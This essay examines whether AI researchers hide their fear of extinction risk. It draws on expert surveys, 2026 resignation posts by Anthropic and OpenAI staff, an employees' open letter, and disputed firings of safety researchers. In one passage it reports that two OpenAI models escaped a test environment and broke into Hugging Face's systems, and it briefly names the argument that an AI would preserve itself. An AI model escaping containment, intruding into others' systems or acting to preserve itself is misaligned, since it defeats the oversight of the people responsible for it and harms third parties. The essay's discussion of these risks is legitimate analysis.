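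People may also not mean 5 percent when they write it. In a study reported in 2023, Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. The same reduction would turn an answer of 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

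AI Impacts replied that someone who thinks the chance is tiny but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a near-zero chance. As far as Grace knew, researchers had observed the effect only once. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though their numbers should have been lower if reflection corrected the error.

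These answers are reasonable but not conclusive. All four ESPAI questions asked for percentages, so their agreement can't show how researchers would answer in a different format. A survey team could test this by randomly giving half of a group of AI researchers the "1 in X" version.

ESPAI shows a large framing effect, meaning that the wording of a question changed the answers. In 2023, respondents collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues reported this gap but could not fully explain it. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people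 think harder about the obstacles.

AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they still refute the idea that nobody working in AI is worried. That is fair, because a person can forecast poorly and still be sincerely worried. But someone whose estimate depends heavily on how the question is worded may have no settled belief about the risk to hide.

### Surveys that asked different questions

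O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London thought that ESPAI treated researchers as forecasters and left no room for other ways of describing their concerns. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they avoided probabilities and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk accounted for only 3 percent of the 3,718 answers. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

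Skeptics can fairly cite this as evidence that researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. It doesn't show that 97 percent are unconcerned, because a person can name only one greatest worry. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in 50 years may be more troubled by fake videos this year. The ESPAI answers fit this pattern. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios.

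The 3 percent also excludes the 4 percent who named the control of AI or its alignment with human values, and the 1 percent who named human disempowerment. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story". She also found that the share was about the same in universities and industry.

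Non-response is a greater problem here than in ESPAI. The team emailed 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 percent of those emailed, which is the figure AI Impacts uses. The team also invited social scientists who study AI and scientists who only apply it, so the two surveys describe somewhat different populations.

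Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the source of the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, and 111 responded. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both statements.

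The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument, which Bengio used in Toronto, that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help. But the pattern doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry, because worried people are also more likely to read them. The sample was small, and most of its ten or so safety researchers came through a fellowship on AI safety.

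All these results are getting old. AI Impacts ran another ESPAI in 2024 and said in an October 2025 FAQ that the results were "coming soon", but that FAQ was still the newest post on its blog in May 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but they collected the answers in summer 2024. Neither survey's published answers can show how researchers have reacted to the rapid progress since then.

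### What anonymous answers can say about hiding

None of these survey teams compared respondents' answers with what the same people said in public, so the surveys did not measure concealment. But one can compare the field's private answers over time with how much people were discussing the risk publicly.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in October 2023, although ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction had all appeared in between. Public alarm rose sharply while worry in the anonymous surveys stayed level or eased. This is evidence against the idea that the whole field suddenly became frightened in 2023. It suggests that many researchers had held moderate worries for years without making them public, perhaps because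 they never had occasion to mention them. A few hundred prominent people could also have changed their minds, as Hinton did, without moving the median.

A researcher can also sound dismissive without hiding anything. In the 2023 survey, 55 percent of the 671 people asked thought concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Some of them probably also gave catastrophe a 5 or 10 percent chance. Such a person might honestly tell a reporter that the public's fears are confused, and the reporter might conclude that the person saw no danger.

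The NLP Community Metasurvey is more useful for testing whether researchers misjudge one another, because Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022) asked respondents both for their own opinions and how many colleagues they thought would agree. The respondents worked on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The team analysed 327 responses, about 5 percent of the researchers they wanted to reach. Of those who took a side, 36 percent found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

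This is Chris Manning's field, and the remaining 64 percent offer some support for the quiet majority he described, at least in mid-2022. But 36 percent is a large minority. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, some comments described technical failures that lead to weapons launches, which is very different from an AI seizing power. Other respondents said they would have agreed with a milder wording.

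Respondents' guesses about their colleagues showed pluralistic ignorance on several subjects. Only 17 percent agreed that making existing methods bigger would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents had predicted that 47 percent would. They also underestimated, by more than 15 points, how many colleagues thought the field's effect on the world was good. Michael and colleagues suggested that pessimists might be too prominent in public debate, which would favour the skeptics. However, respondents were divided over whether artificial general intelligence should be an important concern, and they knew they were divided. Since researchers can be badly wrong about their colleagues on some questions and roughly right on others, nobody can assume that they underestimate, or overestimate, each other's fear of catastrophe.

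Even anonymous answers may not be fully candid. AI Impacts wrote to researchers individually and paid many of them, so a nervous employee might have suspected that the answers could be traced and entered a lower number. If so, the survey understates worry among the people who hide it most carefully.

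## What researchers inside AI companies have said openly, and the skeptics' replies

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts of 8 September 2026 bear on concealment more directly than any survey, because he said he had heard the same people discuss the danger in private and in public. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that executives and senior researchers who express fear privately are more guarded in the press because they want "to sound sensible" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

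### What his colleagues confirmed

Two Anthropic researchers had publicly backed Coxon by the next day. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why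 did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Hubinger's figure is more alarming than a comparison with the ESPAI medians of 5 and 10 percent suggests, because his covered ten years, while the survey answers covered a century or had no time limit.

The posts are good evidence that people at Anthropic are worried, but much weaker evidence of concealment. Hubinger's post, reproduced by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was a reply to the message in which Coxon accused executives of softening their words. "Jacob is correct here" could therefore cover the accusation too, but Hubinger went on to spell out only the belief. Marks was describing how worried senior staff are, and Benton's two words could refer to everything Coxon wrote or only the gist.

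The claim that senior people soften their language therefore rests on Coxon's word. He named nobody and did not compare anyone's private remarks with their public ones. He also spent only four months at Anthropic, which gave him little time to hear its leaders speak freely. He knew OpenAI better and thought its staff worried too little, writing that they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That part of his testimony is closer to LeCun's picture of the people who build AI than to the claim that they hide their worry.

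A public remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could be an example of what Coxon meant. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That phrase could mean extinction or something people would survive. If Amodei says "extinction" in the office, he has softened his language for the press, but Coxon did not report that he says it. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

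Marks's remark about seniority adds a complication, because senior employees do most of the talking to reporters. If they are also the most worried, their interviews should suggest more worry than the average employee feels, unless they soften what they say a good deal. Someone who judged Anthropic by its executives' interviews could overestimate the worry among junior staff and underestimate it among the executives.

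### The employees' letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed it. The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

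The signers warned of a "real risk" that AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

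The statement makes a specific request but never mentions extinction. The 2023 statement did mention it, without requesting anything specific. Someone could sign the new statement because they expected AI to kill everyone, or because they feared a wave of cyberattacks. Some signers explained their reasons in comments beside the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest. Only 76 comments accompanied an early list of 1,171 names, so most signers' reasons are unknown.

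The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signers of the 2026 text. No leader at Meta had signed the 2023 statement, when LeCun was the company's chief AI scientist. Public concern of some kind had therefore spread to his old employer, though the 2026 text was milder than the 2023 statement.

Signing did not always take courage, either. Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Amodei signed it. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their boss, and unworried ones may even have felt some pressure to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, echoed the 2023 organisers' reasoning when he wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That is a narrower matter than how frightened their researchers are.

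### What speaking can cost

Researchers are more likely to hide their worry if they could lose their jobs or reputations by voicing it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed human extinction among the risks, as VentureBeat reported, and asked companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks. About half of them withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These six or seven insiders were clearly willing to raise the danger only anonymously, but they are very few.

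Two people who left OpenAI described limits on what staff could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff. Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for AGI, wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also complained that warnings "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", Fortune (2024) reported.

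Brundage's complaint suggests that people may have a reason to soften their language even when no employer threatens them. The more often critics call alarm a sales pitch, the more a worried executive gains by sounding measured. Coxon described the same motive when he said that executives want to sound sensible. Skeptics who dismiss every warning as marketing may therefore be encouraging executives to hide their worry, even though these skeptics doubt that such hiding is common.

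In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

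The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said in their joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she said the company had given her for recruiting. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what information it believed the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

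All three had called for slower development or raised safety concerns on X the month before, but so had others who kept their jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter and responded to Coxon's posts by saying that the moment "calls for extreme caution". The firings are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI punishes people for saying they are afraid. The researchers themselves say the dispute was largely about how closely staff may work with outsiders.

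Even if everything OpenAI said is true, the firings could still make the remaining employees hide their worry. Wang said the message to colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why". If they believe her, some will keep quiet. The three wrote that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak, but did not say how many.

### What the skeptics replied

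LeCun, who by then had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He said he meant effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have put much money and effort into reducing the risk from AI. He said its followers in AI companies suffer from "paranoia" and called Amodei "completely deluded".

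LeCun had accused company leaders of fear-mongering in 2023, but calling one of them deluded implies that this leader sincerely believes the warnings. He also called talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which counts against the view that companies talk that way to win customers. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress over the harm their work might do. LeCun may think such distress irrational, but it is hard to explain unless the fear is real.

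His explanation helps the skeptics more on prevalence. Suppose 1,000 of a field's 10,000 researchers are worried, and 600 of them work at one company with 800 researchers. Then 75 percent of that company's researchers would be worried, compared with 10 percent of the field. Anthropic may somewhat resemble this company. Forlini notes that many of its founding staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, though Amodei denies being an adherent and the company says its employees hold diverse views. Hubinger and Marks may know about their colleagues, but they can't speak for university researchers or for engineers at companies with a different culture.

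Skeptics about the danger can still accept that the people building AI fear it. Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accepted Coxon's evidence about what these people believe but rejected the forecast. He liked the thread because it "cast light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking", and he presumed such thinking was common there but not universal. But he saw little reason to trust their judgement outside their technical work, and he complained that nobody in their camp had explained in any detail how a hostile superintelligence would kill literally everyone.

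Marcus also argued that the alarm has enriched the companies, since investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns that AI will kill us all. He was describing an effect of the warnings, but other critics alleged a self-interested motive, as Ng had in 2023. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion.

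This charge fits Coxon badly. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of gambling with people's lives and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be unlikely to raise the value of its shares. Some skeptics pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, according to paddo. That shows he planned the publicity, but a sincere person with something urgent to say might do the same.

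The charge is harder to dismiss for Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. But Hubinger had just told potential investors that the company did not know how to control the technology it was racing to build, which would probably discourage them from buying shares.

### Whether worry stated this openly is still hidden

Long before September 2026, prominent people had given figures like Hubinger's. Hinton had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk as high as 20 percent. Coxon himself told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" about the possibility. Others had also resigned with public warnings. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that Leike's post drew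 about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Much of what looked like a disclosure was therefore already public, but it now reached far more people.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which each person who speaks makes it safer for the next to reveal a private view. He is right only if the people who spoke up had been holding back. In the posts that reporters quoted, neither Hubinger nor Marks said he had been. Lichtenberg suggests another process, the availability cascade, in which people find an idea more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. This can make people seem to agree more than they do. Either process would produce a sudden burst of alarmed posts, so the burst alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

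The belief that AI could kill everyone is no longer a secret, at least at Anthropic. Some of its leaders may still be more frightened than they sound, and employees elsewhere may be saying nothing. The September posts can't show how many such people there are, because they came from researchers who were willing to be named.
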